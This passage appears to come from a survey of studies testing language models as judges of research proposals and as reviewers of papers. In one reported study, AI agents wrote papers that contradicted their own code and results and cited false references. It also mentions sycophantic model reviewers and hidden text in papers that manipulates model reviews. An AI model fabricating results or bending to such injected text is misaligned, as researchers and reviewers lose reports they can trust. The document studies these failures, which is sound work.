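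AI graders and doctoral students in American politics then compared the models' proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's published papers, without knowing which was which. They chose which proposal's design would answer its question more convincingly and, separately, which proposal would teach them more about an important question.

Almost every model from before 2026 lost to Snyder on design, and GPT-4 won only 9% of its comparisons. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 won more often than they lost. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which cannot separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. The newer models looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule determines whom a policy affects.

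The comparison may make the models look better than they are. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and Snyder had to find real data and carry out every design. Nobody has tried to carry out the models' designs, and the prompting ideas that Si and colleagues tested lost their advantage when carried out. Still, the result fits Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that Opus 5.5 beat human experts at designing experiments when the research problem was fixed.

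The models' questions mostly failed to match Snyder's, which graders found substantially more valuable. However, the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that models may not yet have learned what makes a political science question important, or that importance in such a field may be too subjective to give a model a clear target. They also wonder whether people value a research question partly because a person came up with it.

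Graders can prefer Snyder's questions overall while agreeing with each other little more often than chance. If each grader independently chose Snyder's question in 65% of pairs, two graders would agree only 0.65² + 0.35², or about 55%, of the time. Their choices would show a clear overall preference for Snyder but would be almost useless for deciding which individual questions were good. A model could learn from them that graders tend to prefer questions like Snyder's without learning how to pick the best of ten.

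### Judging arguments and designing evaluations

Some AI safety research consists mainly of argument and has no experiment to design. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of this kind of reasoning. The largest, LMCA, makes up 60% of the index and measures how closely a model's ratings of 1,461 arguments match experts' ratings. The arguments cover topics including philosophy, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI. Of the other two tests, one checks whether a model's stated beliefs are logically consistent, and the other checks whether it can answer questions about decision theory.

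The index runs from 0 (random guessing) to 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even ideal ratings would score about 85 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings are noisy. This puts the ceiling for the whole index at about 91. In August 2026, Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and a rough extrapolation suggests that models will approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

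Opus 5 leads on this index but scored 51% on TASTE, which suggests that rating an argument and choosing a proposal draw on different skills. The contrast is less clear because Opus 5 scored 62% on TASTE under other instructions. LMCA also depends heavily on one person's judgment, since Cooper rated nearly all the arguments. For about 50 of them, four to six people gave independent ratings and then discussed them for seven or eight hours in total. METR (2026) has since used LMCA as one of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1.

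In November 2026, METR published results on other tasks that a computer cannot easily score (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also had models design new evaluations of AI systems, which requires choosing both something worth measuring and a way to measure it. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

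## Can models spot a flawed study design or an idea that is not new?

Experts' choices between two proposals depend heavily on how they weigh importance against tractability. Soundness and novelty look easier to judge, because a judge can look for specific things, such as a missing control or an earlier paper with the same idea. Models might therefore do better at judging soundness and novelty than they did at predicting overall preferences.

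### Screening plans for soundness

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 research plans from papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. A language model extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper, leaving out the results, and two other models checked the extracts against the paper. ICLR reviewers score a paper's soundness separately from its overall merit, and the researchers used only papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar soundness scores. They labeled a plan strong if its average soundness score was at least 3 out of 4 and weak if it was at most 2. They dropped the plans in between, which left 641 strong plans and 458 weak ones.

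One of the weak plans proposes using the absolute value as an activation function, the step that transforms each artificial neuron's output. The prediction is that this function will suit image generation, but the plan tests this only by comparing generated pictures of handwritten digits by eye.

Under the standard prompt, each model justified its judgment step by step and rated the plan's rigor as high or low. On average, the models rated 91.8% of the strong plans as high, but also 74.0% of the weak ones. Ho and colleagues call this an optimism bias. They then used a strict prompt, in which they instructed the models to choose "low" unless the evidence of rigor was compelling. The share of weak plans rated high fell to 19.9%, but the share of strong plans rated high also fell, to 36.2%.

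| Plans approved (%) | Weak, standard prompt | Strong, standard prompt | Weak, strict prompt | Strong, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 74.0 | 91.8 | 19.9 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8 | 97.2 | 27.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8 | 94.8 | 5.6 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3 | 98.1 | 23.6 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0 | 99.4 | 60.7 | 76.1 |

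The strict prompt mostly raised the threshold for approval. A higher threshold rejects more weak plans, but it also rejects more strong ones and doesn't make a judge better at telling them apart. The difference between a judge's approval rates for strong and weak plans is a rough measure of that ability, since a judge that approved plans at random would approve both equally often. The difference averaged 17.8 percentage points with the standard prompt and 16.3 with the strict one.

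For Opus 4.6 the difference rose from 25 points to 39, which looks like an improvement. However, the difference also depends on the threshold. It is zero for a judge that approves everything or nothing, and largest somewhere in between, even if the judge's ranking of the plans never changes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate sensitivity from caution, corrects for this with

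*d*′ = *z*(recall) − *z*(false-positive rate),

where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area below it. Guessing gives a *d*′ of 0. For Opus 4.6, *d*′ fell from 1.3 to 1.0 under the strict prompt. The prompt gave it a more useful threshold without making it better at recognizing weak plans.

GPT-5.4 did about equally well with the standard prompt (*d*′ also about 1.0). These were the two best results on Ho and colleagues' combined accuracy measure. But GPT-5.4 rejected every plan under the strict prompt. A prompt that works for one model may therefore fail with another, so a research team would have to test each combination of model and prompt on plans whose quality it already knows.

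The models' explanations suggest one reason for their optimism. One weak plan proposed to train a speech model on both sound and video but run it on only one of them, which would supposedly make it more efficient. GPT-5.4 pointed out that the plan included no specific measure of efficiency but still approved it. Opus 4.6 suggested that the plan might cover efficiency implicitly. Both models found the gap but gave it little weight. The standard prompt may have encouraged this, because its description of a low-rigor plan mentions "fundamental flaws", which could imply that lesser flaws are acceptable.

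### Are the labels fair to the models?

ICLR reviewers read whole papers, while the models read only plans. A plan could therefore look sound but have a low score because of the paper's results, and a model that approved it would not be making a mistake.

To test this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the same text the models saw, with one researcher per plan. With the standard prompt, the models approved 64.8% of the plans that the researchers considered unsound. They approved almost the same share, 65.3%, of the plans in this set that the ICLR labels marked as unsound.

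The reported percentages also imply that the researchers approved 69 of the 119 plans that the ICLR labels marked as strong (58%) and 17 of the 208 marked as weak (8%). No model separated the two groups as well with either prompt. The plans therefore contained enough information for an expert to recognize most of the weak ones, so missing results can't explain most of the models' false approvals.

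The objection is more convincing for the strict prompt. The researchers rejected 42% of the plans that ICLR reviewers had considered sound, so some of the models' rejections may have been reasonable given what the plans showed. But with the strict prompt, the models also rejected about two-thirds of the plans that the researchers approved. They rejected 61% of the strong plans whose papers ICLR had selected for a talk or spotlight, compared with 64% of all strong plans. Only one researcher judged each plan, so it is unclear how often a second would have agreed.

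### Other explanations for the optimism

Some models may have been trained on the papers or their reviews, but this contamination does not seem to explain the results, because exposure to a negative review should help a model reject the paper. On papers submitted to ICLR 2026, models whose training data ended before the submissions approved 77.5% of weak plans, compared with 73.9% across all years. Removing the names of methods changed the rates by only about one percentage point.

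Access to earlier research did not solve the problem either. Ho and colleagues tested ScholarEval, a system that searches the literature and scores an idea's methods from 0 to 10. With a passing mark of 7, it approved more than 97% of the weak plans. At 8, it still approved 65.7% of the weak plans, close to the 73.3% of strong plans it approved.

A Qwen3.5 model approved about 81% of weak plans both before and after the training that makes chatbots agreeable, so that training probably doesn't explain the high approval rate. Within the same family, the share of weak plans approved rose from 69% for a model with 2 billion parameters to 81% for one with 35 billion.

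Models' judgments do depend on the content of a plan. Ho and colleagues took 100 strong plans and replaced the datasets and measurements with ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%. But this flaw is extreme, and they tested only one model on it. In the lie-detection plan described earlier, where every lie follows an instruction, the dataset and measurement are each suitable, and the flaw comes from how they fit together.

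The average model was slightly worse at telling strong plans from weak ones than a simple rule that approves every plan above a certain length. The rule would accept 63.3% of the strong plans and 41.5% of the weak ones, a difference of 22 points, compared with 18 for the average model. However, Ho and colleagues used the labels to set the length, which favors the rule. The better models clearly beat it. All 12 models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

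### Recognizing an idea that is not new

Judging novelty requires knowing what other researchers have done and deciding whether the idea differs from it in a way that matters. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid et al., 2026) tested six models on this task. The novel ideas came from 154 papers that ICLR accepted in 2026. Each paper was in the top tenth of its research area by average rating, most of its reviewers praised its originality, and none disputed it. The 145 less novel ideas came from rejected papers in the bottom tenth, where most reviewers disputed the originality and none praised it. Opus 4.6 found the passages about originality in the reviews, and a PhD student agreed with its reading of 47 out of 50 passages. The six models saw only the papers' abstracts, without the results.

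Systems that generate research ideas often use such judges to filter their own output, so Sternlicht and colleagues also needed ideas written by a model. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 154 novel ideas, given only the name of a research area, and assumed that each would be less novel than the top ICLR paper it was paired with. A computer science professor checked 30 of the pairs, including 25 where Opus 4.6 had disagreed with that assumption. The professor did not know which idea came from a model and chose the human idea as more novel in all 30 pairs.

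The main prompt included a detailed definition of novelty. Sternlicht and colleagues also tried two short prompts. In the first, they told the models that reviewers at a top conference had judged one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. In the second, they asked only which idea was novel.

| Correct choices, ties counted as half (%) | Two human ideas, main prompt | Human and model idea, main prompt | Human and model idea, reviewers mentioned | Human and model idea, reviewers not mentioned |
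|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 57 | 66 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82 | 72 | 96 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83 | 88 | 100 | 86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87 | 67 | 83 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 77 | 84 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85 | 81 | 95 | 46 |

On pairs of human ideas, the models were wrong 13% to 20% of the time, which is a high error rate for papers from opposite ends of the ratings. The models may be even worse at judging novelty than this suggests, because the novel papers were also better in other ways, and a judge could often choose correctly by recognizing the better paper.

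Five of the six models did worse when one idea in the pair was generated by a model, and the wording of the question mattered much more on these pairs. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 95% of the time when the prompt mentioned reviewers and 46% when it did not, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, whether or not the assumption about generated ideas holds. Mentioning reviewers may have led the models to look for the idea that resembled an accepted paper, which was always the human one in these pairs. The effect remained after Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas in one format, so differences in writing style don't explain it.

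Such instability could change the result of a study that compares two idea generators. When Sternlicht and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare its own ideas with those of Opus 4.5, it chose the Opus ideas in 38% of pairs with the main prompt and 67% with the prompt that mentioned reviewers.

### Does searching the literature help?

Sternlicht and colleagues tested whether six models judge ideas better when they can see earlier work, since an idea is new or old only relative to that work. They gave the models abstracts of five related papers for each idea. On pairs containing a generated idea, this raised the scores of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 by about 11 points each. The other four models' scores changed by less than 5 points, and two of them fell.

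A more thorough search did not help much. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol could run unlimited web searches before judging whether a single idea was novel. It scored 78 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to novel and less novel ideas. Opus 4.6 scored 11 points higher with only five abstracts, at a tenth of the cost.

To find out why, Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases that GPT-5.4 had judged correctly without the abstracts but wrongly with them. It rejected some novel ideas as combinations of known parts after matching each part to a different earlier paper, even though reviewers had praised the combination. It also called generated ideas new when none of the five papers covered the whole idea, although it had recognized them as unoriginal without the abstracts. The prompt probably encouraged this by asking about novelty "in relation to the provided related work".

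The search also excluded papers from the six months before the submission deadline, to avoid finding early copies of the papers under review. Reviewers could therefore know about recent work that the models could not find.

Purpose-built tools did no better. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, 2025) presented a novelty checker that retrieves and ranks earlier papers, and reported about 13% higher agreement than existing methods. Shahid also co-wrote the 2026 study, which retested the checker. With Opus 4.6, the checker scored 56 on the human ideas, while a single plain prompt to the same model scored 78 for less than a sixth of the cost.

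### Disguised copies of published papers

A copy of a published paper is certainly not new, so copies can test a novelty check without relying on reviewers' partly subjective opinions. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 disguise 95 recent papers in four ways each, from changing the voice to rebuilding the argument from a different theoretical starting point. They gave each of the 380 disguised proposals to several novelty checks, along with up to 20 papers that included the original. They also collected 400 generated ideas that were not found in the most closely related earlier papers but that researchers later published, at least in part. A good check should reject the copies and approve these ideas.

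The check from The AI Scientist caught all 380 copies but also rejected 52% of the new ideas. The check by Si and colleagues also caught every copy but rejected 96% of the new ideas. It still rejected 359 of the 380 copies after Liu and colleagues removed the originals, so it was rejecting almost everything. The check from CoI-Agent did much better, catching 368 copies and rejecting only 3.8% of the new ideas. All these checks used Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, so the differences came from their procedures.

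Liu and colleagues built a novelty check called ClaimNov, which splits a proposal into its main claims. For each claim, it finds the most similar earlier ones and rates how fully they cover it. A judge model then decides whether the proposal as a whole is new. ClaimNov caught 367 copies and rejected 1.5% of the new ideas. Under a stricter rule, which rejected any proposal with a central claim that earlier work covered, it rejected 57% of the new ideas. Good research usually builds on known parts, and GPT-5.4 also failed to account for this when it dismissed novel combinations.

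These results are better than those of Sternlicht and colleagues partly because the task was easier. The original was always among a small number of papers, so the check did not have to find it. Copies are also easier to recognize than ideas that only partly overlap with earlier work. ClaimNov rejected only 18% of the generated ideas that another model had matched to a single earlier paper, although those matches were less reliable than the deliberate copies. Sonnet 4.6 also wrote both the disguised copies and the new ideas that it later judged, which may have affected the scores.

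A model can give good reasons and still misjudge an idea's novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) used its benchmark, RINoBench, to show that models' reasoning closely resembled human experts' explanations, but their novelty judgments differed significantly from the experts'. Similarly, GPT-5.4 noticed the missing efficiency measure but still approved the plan.

### Stating what would prove the idea wrong

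Models may find proposals hard to judge because a fluent proposal can leave out what its experiment is supposed to show. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to solve this in *What Proves You Wrong* by requiring every proposal in their benchmark, Lit2Test, to have six parts: a gap in the literature, a hypothesis, the smallest experiment that could test it, the measurement that will decide whether it holds, the result that would support it, and the result that would prove it wrong. Scientific journals use a similar approach in registered reports, where researchers commit to their predictions before collecting data.

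For example, one paper reported that a language model answering questions about long documents invents fewer facts if it first retrieves the relevant passages and then reasons about them. Another found that retrieving more text was enough to reduce invented facts. In a good proposal, researchers would plan to give both methods the same amount of text, count the unsupported claims, and say in advance which result would show that the separate reasoning step doesn't help.

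Wang and colleagues gave four models 200 such groups of four related papers and asked each model for one proposal per group. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the proposals in 1,200 pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. It chose the same winner both times in 950 pairs. Based on those pairs, GPT-5.2 ranked first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. This ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 random resamples of the pairs, and a second judge model produced it too. In the other 250 pairs, about a fifth of the total, the winner changed with the order or the judge called at least one tie, even with the required structure.

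Falsifiability, the benchmark's central requirement, rarely decided a comparison. In a closer analysis of 180 judgments, the proposals differed on it in only 33, and it was the sole deciding factor in one. Almost every model could name a result that would refute its hypothesis. The proposals differed more in whether the experiment was small and feasible and whether the measurement could settle the question. Requiring a falsifying result made proposals easier to check but did not improve their quality.

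Wang and colleagues also damaged one part of a proposal at a time to see whether the judge would notice. When the damage was obvious, the judge preferred the original in all 40 comparisons for each of the three parts tested. When the damage was subtler, it still usually preferred the original, but the damaged part's score fell by only 0.6 to 0.8 points on a 0-to-4 scale, compared with 1.7 to 2.0 for obvious damage.

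Three computer science undergraduates compared 90 of the pairs. Of the 60 pairs where the judge was consistent, 39 had a clear majority winner, and the judge picked the same winner in 34 of them (87%). But the students often disagreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24). A shared format helped the group rank the models in the same overall order as the judge, but it did not make the choice between two individual proposals clear.

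Nobody ran the proposed experiments. A plan can also state what would refute its hypothesis and still be unsound. For example, the lie-detection team could write that accuracy below 90% would prove its hypothesis wrong. But because every lie was told on instruction, a higher score still wouldn't show that the probe detects lies rather than the instruction to lie.

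## Do model reviews of finished papers match expert reviews?

Reviewers of a finished paper can see the results, unlike judges of research plans. Researchers can compare a model's reviews with many thousands of expert reviews published by conferences. Most of these comparisons use ICLR papers. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference that releases all its decisions, including rejections.

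### Comments, scores and decisions

A model's review can match an expert's in its comments, its score, or its recommendation to accept or reject the paper. A match on one does not guarantee a match on the others.

To compare comments, researchers can split each review into separate points and count how many of the model's points a human reviewer also made. Human reviewers of the same paper often notice different things, so this overlap should be compared with the overlap between two human reviews. In an early study, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 comment on full papers. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, report that the overlap with human reviewers' points averaged 30.9% for papers in Nature journals and 39.2% for ICLR papers, about the same as between two human reviewers. Of 308 researchers in a user study, 57.4% found GPT-4's feedback helpful, and 82.4%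 preferred it to at least some human reviews. However, counting shared points gives a fatal flaw the same weight as an unclear sentence, so it can't show whether the model distinguished serious problems from minor ones.

Comparing a model's scores with experts' scores requires both the correlation and the average difference between them. If a model scores every paper two points higher than the experts do, the correlation is perfect, but the model would accept many papers the experts would reject. The average difference is zero when a model gives every paper the experts' average score, even though such a model can't tell a good paper from a bad one.

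Studies usually score a model's accept-or-reject decisions by the share of papers on which they match the conference's. This share depends heavily on the mix of papers. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so a rule that rejects everything would be right about 68% of the time, but only 50% of the time in a test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers.

### Three models review the same 300 papers

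*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, August 2026) compared reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference had chosen 100 for talks, accepted 100 as posters and rejected 100. The researchers matched the three groups by topic, removed any sign of the decision from the papers and turned off web search. Each model reviewed every paper once and rated it 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, where 4 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it.

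| Median rating | Rejected papers | Posters | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average for each paper) | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers significantly higher ratings than rejected ones. GPT-5.4's and Opus 4.6's ratings of rejected papers and posters did not differ significantly from the human averages. Gemini was far more generous. It would have accepted at least half of the rejected papers, and it gave 16 of them an 8 ("accept, good paper"). A higher acceptance threshold would correct for this, but Gemini's ratings also separated accepted from rejected papers less clearly than the other models' did.

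None of the models rated talks significantly higher than posters, although the human reviewers did. This comparison favors the human reviewers because the conference used their ratings to choose the talks. The human score also averages several reviews, so it can show finer differences than a single rating on a six-step scale. A second group of experts might not have rated the talks higher either, since the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 rarely agreed on which papers deserved distinction.

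The models' and people's comments differed more in emphasis than in subject. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses mentioned in both sets of reviews into 14 themes. A lack of comparisons with existing methods came up more often in the models' reviews, while neglect of computing costs came up more often in people's. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 older papers and found that human reviews focused more on novelty and clear presentation, and the model's reviews on experimental rigor and technical details. One possible reason is that a reader can spot a missing comparison from the paper's tables but can't judge novelty from the paper alone.

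### Predicting the decision

In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) tested accept-or-reject decisions on a larger sample of 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They instructed gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to play different kinds of reviewer, such as a theorist who cared most about formal arguments and an empiricist who cared most about experiments. A "metareviewer" then read all the reviews, checked their claims against the paper and decided whether to accept it.

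The metareviewer's decision matched the conference's for 81.8% of the papers, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The individual model reviewers were less accurate, with the theorist scoring 72% and the empiricist 68%. A majority vote of all the model reviewers scored 75%. A reviewer told to be critical scored 54%, and one told to be permissive scored 47%. Rejecting every paper would have scored about 55% and accepting every paper about 45%, so these two reviewers had almost no ability to distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones.

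The sample was probably easier to judge than a real conference's submissions. Talks and spotlights made up two-thirds of its accepted papers but only 16% of all the papers ICLR accepted that year, and such papers should be easier to recognize than borderline posters. But the human reviewers again had an advantage, because their own scores had influenced the decisions.

Individual model reviewers agreed only slightly with human reviewers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.1 to 0.2 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A system can therefore predict a committee's decision fairly well without matching any one reviewer's opinion.

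The model reviewers got worse when they read a reply that another model had written on behalf of the paper's author. These replies could clear up misunderstandings and promise improvements but had no new experiments to report. The empiricist's F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy out of 100, fell from 70.7 to 60.4, and the theorist's fell from 71.9 to 63.6, mainly because they accepted more papers that the conference had rejected. Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in to whoever they are talking to. If so, a research team should be careful about letting people argue with a judge model about their own proposals.

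### Inflated and compressed scores

Models can also make systematic errors in their scores. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, had GPT-4o review papers from three 2025 conferences. They chose this 2024 model because a newer one might have been trained on the original reviews. GPT-4o gave almost every ICLR paper a 6 or a 7, whatever the human reviewers thought of it. For papers without detectable AI assistance, its scores averaged 1.6 points higher than the human reviewers' scores. The difference was only 0.7 points among accepted papers, so weak papers benefited most.

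The same model, GPT-4o, was too strict when it worked from other people's reviews. Sharma and colleagues gave it the reviews of 230 papers and asked for a final decision on each. It accepted 44, all of which were among the 107 that the conference had accepted. Since GPT-4o was too lenient when it scored papers itself, no single correction would have fixed both problems.

Only some newer models inflate their ratings. GPT-5-mini overrated papers that human reviewers had scored low, and its ratings changed considerably with its instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rated rejected papers too highly, but GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did not.

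A narrow range of scores would do little harm if the better papers still came out on top. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested this for the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated system that scores papers on ICLR's scale. They used 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2025. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher on average, while the automated reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.59 among accepted papers and 0.75 among rejected ones. If both sets of scores are roughly normal, the probability that a random accepted paper outscores a random rejected one is

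Φ(0.25/√(0.59² + 0.75²)) ≈ 0.60,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. Guessing would give 0.50, so the order of the papers mostly did not survive.

Zhang and colleagues also read each automated review and judged whether it amounted to an acceptance. The system accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. At a conference that accepts 32% of submissions, the system would match the conference's decision about 57% of the time, compared with 68% for rejecting every paper.

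### Do models prefer model-written text?

Many reviewers now use a model to help write reviews. Sharma and colleagues estimated from the reviews' vocabulary that a model had written or substantially changed about 27% of reviews at the most recent ICLR in their data. They then looked for favoritism in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences.

Sharma and colleagues found no clear evidence that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR favored AI-assisted papers. Compared with other reviews, AI-assisted reviews scored papers without AI assistance 0.25 points higher and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher, a gap of 0.38 points. But AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak submissions, and AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general. Comparing reviews of the same paper reduced the gap to about 0.10 points, which could be due to chance.

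That analysis covered real submissions, in which a person probably did most of the research. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested papers that models had written from start to finish. For each of 100 ICLR papers, the researchers had two DeepSeek models write another paper from the same keywords. The models predicted results instead of running experiments, and the researchers limited each predicted improvement to the size of the one in the matching human paper.

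GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored the model-written papers higher than the human ones, by an average of 0.14 to 0.33 points, even though the experiments in the model-written papers had never taken place. With a passing mark of 6, GPT-5.5 accepted 56% of the model-written papers and 47% of the human ones. The other two each accepted 71% of the model-written papers and less than half of the human ones.

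People did not share this preference. Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the models had most favored the model-written paper and showed each pair to two annotators with graduate training in computer science, who did not know which paper was which. The annotators chose the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgments, chose the model-written one in 10, and called three ties. That split could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that people prefer the human-written papers. The models were also most likely to have made a mistake on pairs with such extreme scores, so people and models may disagree less about a typical pair.

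The models' preference may be partly for the writing. When Li and colleagues had a model polish 40% of the text in human papers without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Some of the polished passages may have been clearer, but a quarter of a point is enough to move a borderline paper above the threshold.

The same three AI reviewers undervalued papers about the limitations and risks of AI models, such as studies of bias or of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Li and colleagues paired each of these papers with one that proposed a new method and had the same score from human reviewers. The AI reviewers scored the papers on limitations 0.3 to 0.5 points lower. One speculative explanation is that they learned in training to prefer a positive tone. Much alignment research is about finding ways that models fail, so a judge with this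 bias could rank an alignment team's most useful proposals near the bottom.

### Checking the code behind a paper

A reviewer who sees only the manuscript often cannot tell whether the results are real. Zhang and colleagues had three AI agents produce 39 computer science papers each. For each paper, the agent started from a broad topic, came up with the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the text. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave the papers by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an average score of 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 it would give the average human submission to ICLR.

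The researchers then had all three agents review every paper with access to the code, logs and results. Two of the researchers also inspected each paper and its files.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and results | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that contradicted their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
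| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |

Some papers reported numbers that did not match the experiment's output, and others compared their method with alternatives that the agent never ran. Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared once reviewers could see the files. Codex rarely invented anything, but 41% of its papers relied on experiments that were too small, such as a test on a single dataset.

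The agents were too generous even with the files. The researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. A human reviewer who saw only the manuscript would also have missed many of the false results. This problem matters more for agents because they can produce papers cheaply, at about $9 each in this study.

Some research systems use an automated reviewer to decide which of their own papers to keep. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that the reviewer usually belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the paper. A model that is good at writing convincing papers may therefore also be good at getting them past the reviewer.

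Access to code does not help models catch flaws in a paper's reasoning. Dycke and Gurevych (2026) altered papers so that the results, interpretations and claims were no longer consistent with one another, then gave them to a range of automated reviewers. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews. Models also fail to reject unsound plans, but here the paper contained the evidence that should have changed the review.

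### Models as assistants to reviewers

Two large conferences have used models in live reviewing without letting them score papers or make decisions. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at ICLR 2025. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the paper and a reviewer's draft, then sent the reviewer private suggestions about vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The system did not see the reviewer's scores and was designed not to suggest new criticisms.

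The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews, and 18,946 of these received feedback. Most of the other selected reviews either needed none or had feedback that failed an automatic quality check. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Machine-learning researchers who compared drafts with revised reviews, without knowing which was which, found the revised ones clearer and more informative. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* also reports that authors' replies were 48 words longer on average when the reviewer had been selected for feedback. Longer discussions are not necessarily better, though, and none of these measures shows whether the conference accepted better papers.

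AAAI, another large AI conference, went further and had a model write whole reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review for the 2026 conference received one clearly labeled AI review and at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in stages, which covered, among other things, the correctness of the methods and the significance of the work. It could run code and search the web, and it then criticized and revised its own draft. It finished all the reviews in less than a day, at under $1 per paper.

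In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). Participants also rated the AI reviews as more likely to exaggerate minor issues and to contain technical errors. Of the reviewers and committee members who responded, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked something a person would probably have caught, and 46.6% agreed that it had found something a person would probably have missed. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

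The overall comparison may favor the AI reviews because the mix of raters differed. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and an author may resent a human reviewer who recommended rejection. Reviewers and committee members also tended to prefer the AI reviews, but by a smaller margin than authors did.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system by planting 783 errors in published papers. The full system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% using a single prompt. It caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those about a paper's significance. The test did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that listed every conceivable problem would have scored well.

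False alarms matter less when a model assists a reviewer than when it replaces one. A reviewer who receives ten suggestions can use the two good ones and ignore the rest, though reading them all takes some time. To replace the reviewer, a model would have to decide which of the ten problems are serious, weigh them against the paper's strengths and choose a score comparable with those of other papers. In written comments on the AAAI reviews, the most frequent complaint was poor judgment of novelty, significance and impact. The ICLR system did not need to make such judgments, because it only had to check a review against the paper.

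A team that asks a model to pick one of ten proposals is asking it to make the judgment that the ICLR system avoided. The team also has fewer safeguards than the AAAI committee, which could compare the model's reviews with human reviews of every paper. Zhu and colleagues found that text hidden in a paper can manipulate a model's review, which makes relying on the model's scores riskier.

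## Can models foresee which research a field will pursue and value?

Reviewers have to guess how useful a piece of research will be. After a year or two, other researchers' papers show which work they built on. Evaluators can use this record to test models in two ways. They can ask a model to predict which of two older papers gained more citations, or have it write proposals and compare them with what researchers published next.

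### Ranking papers by their later citations

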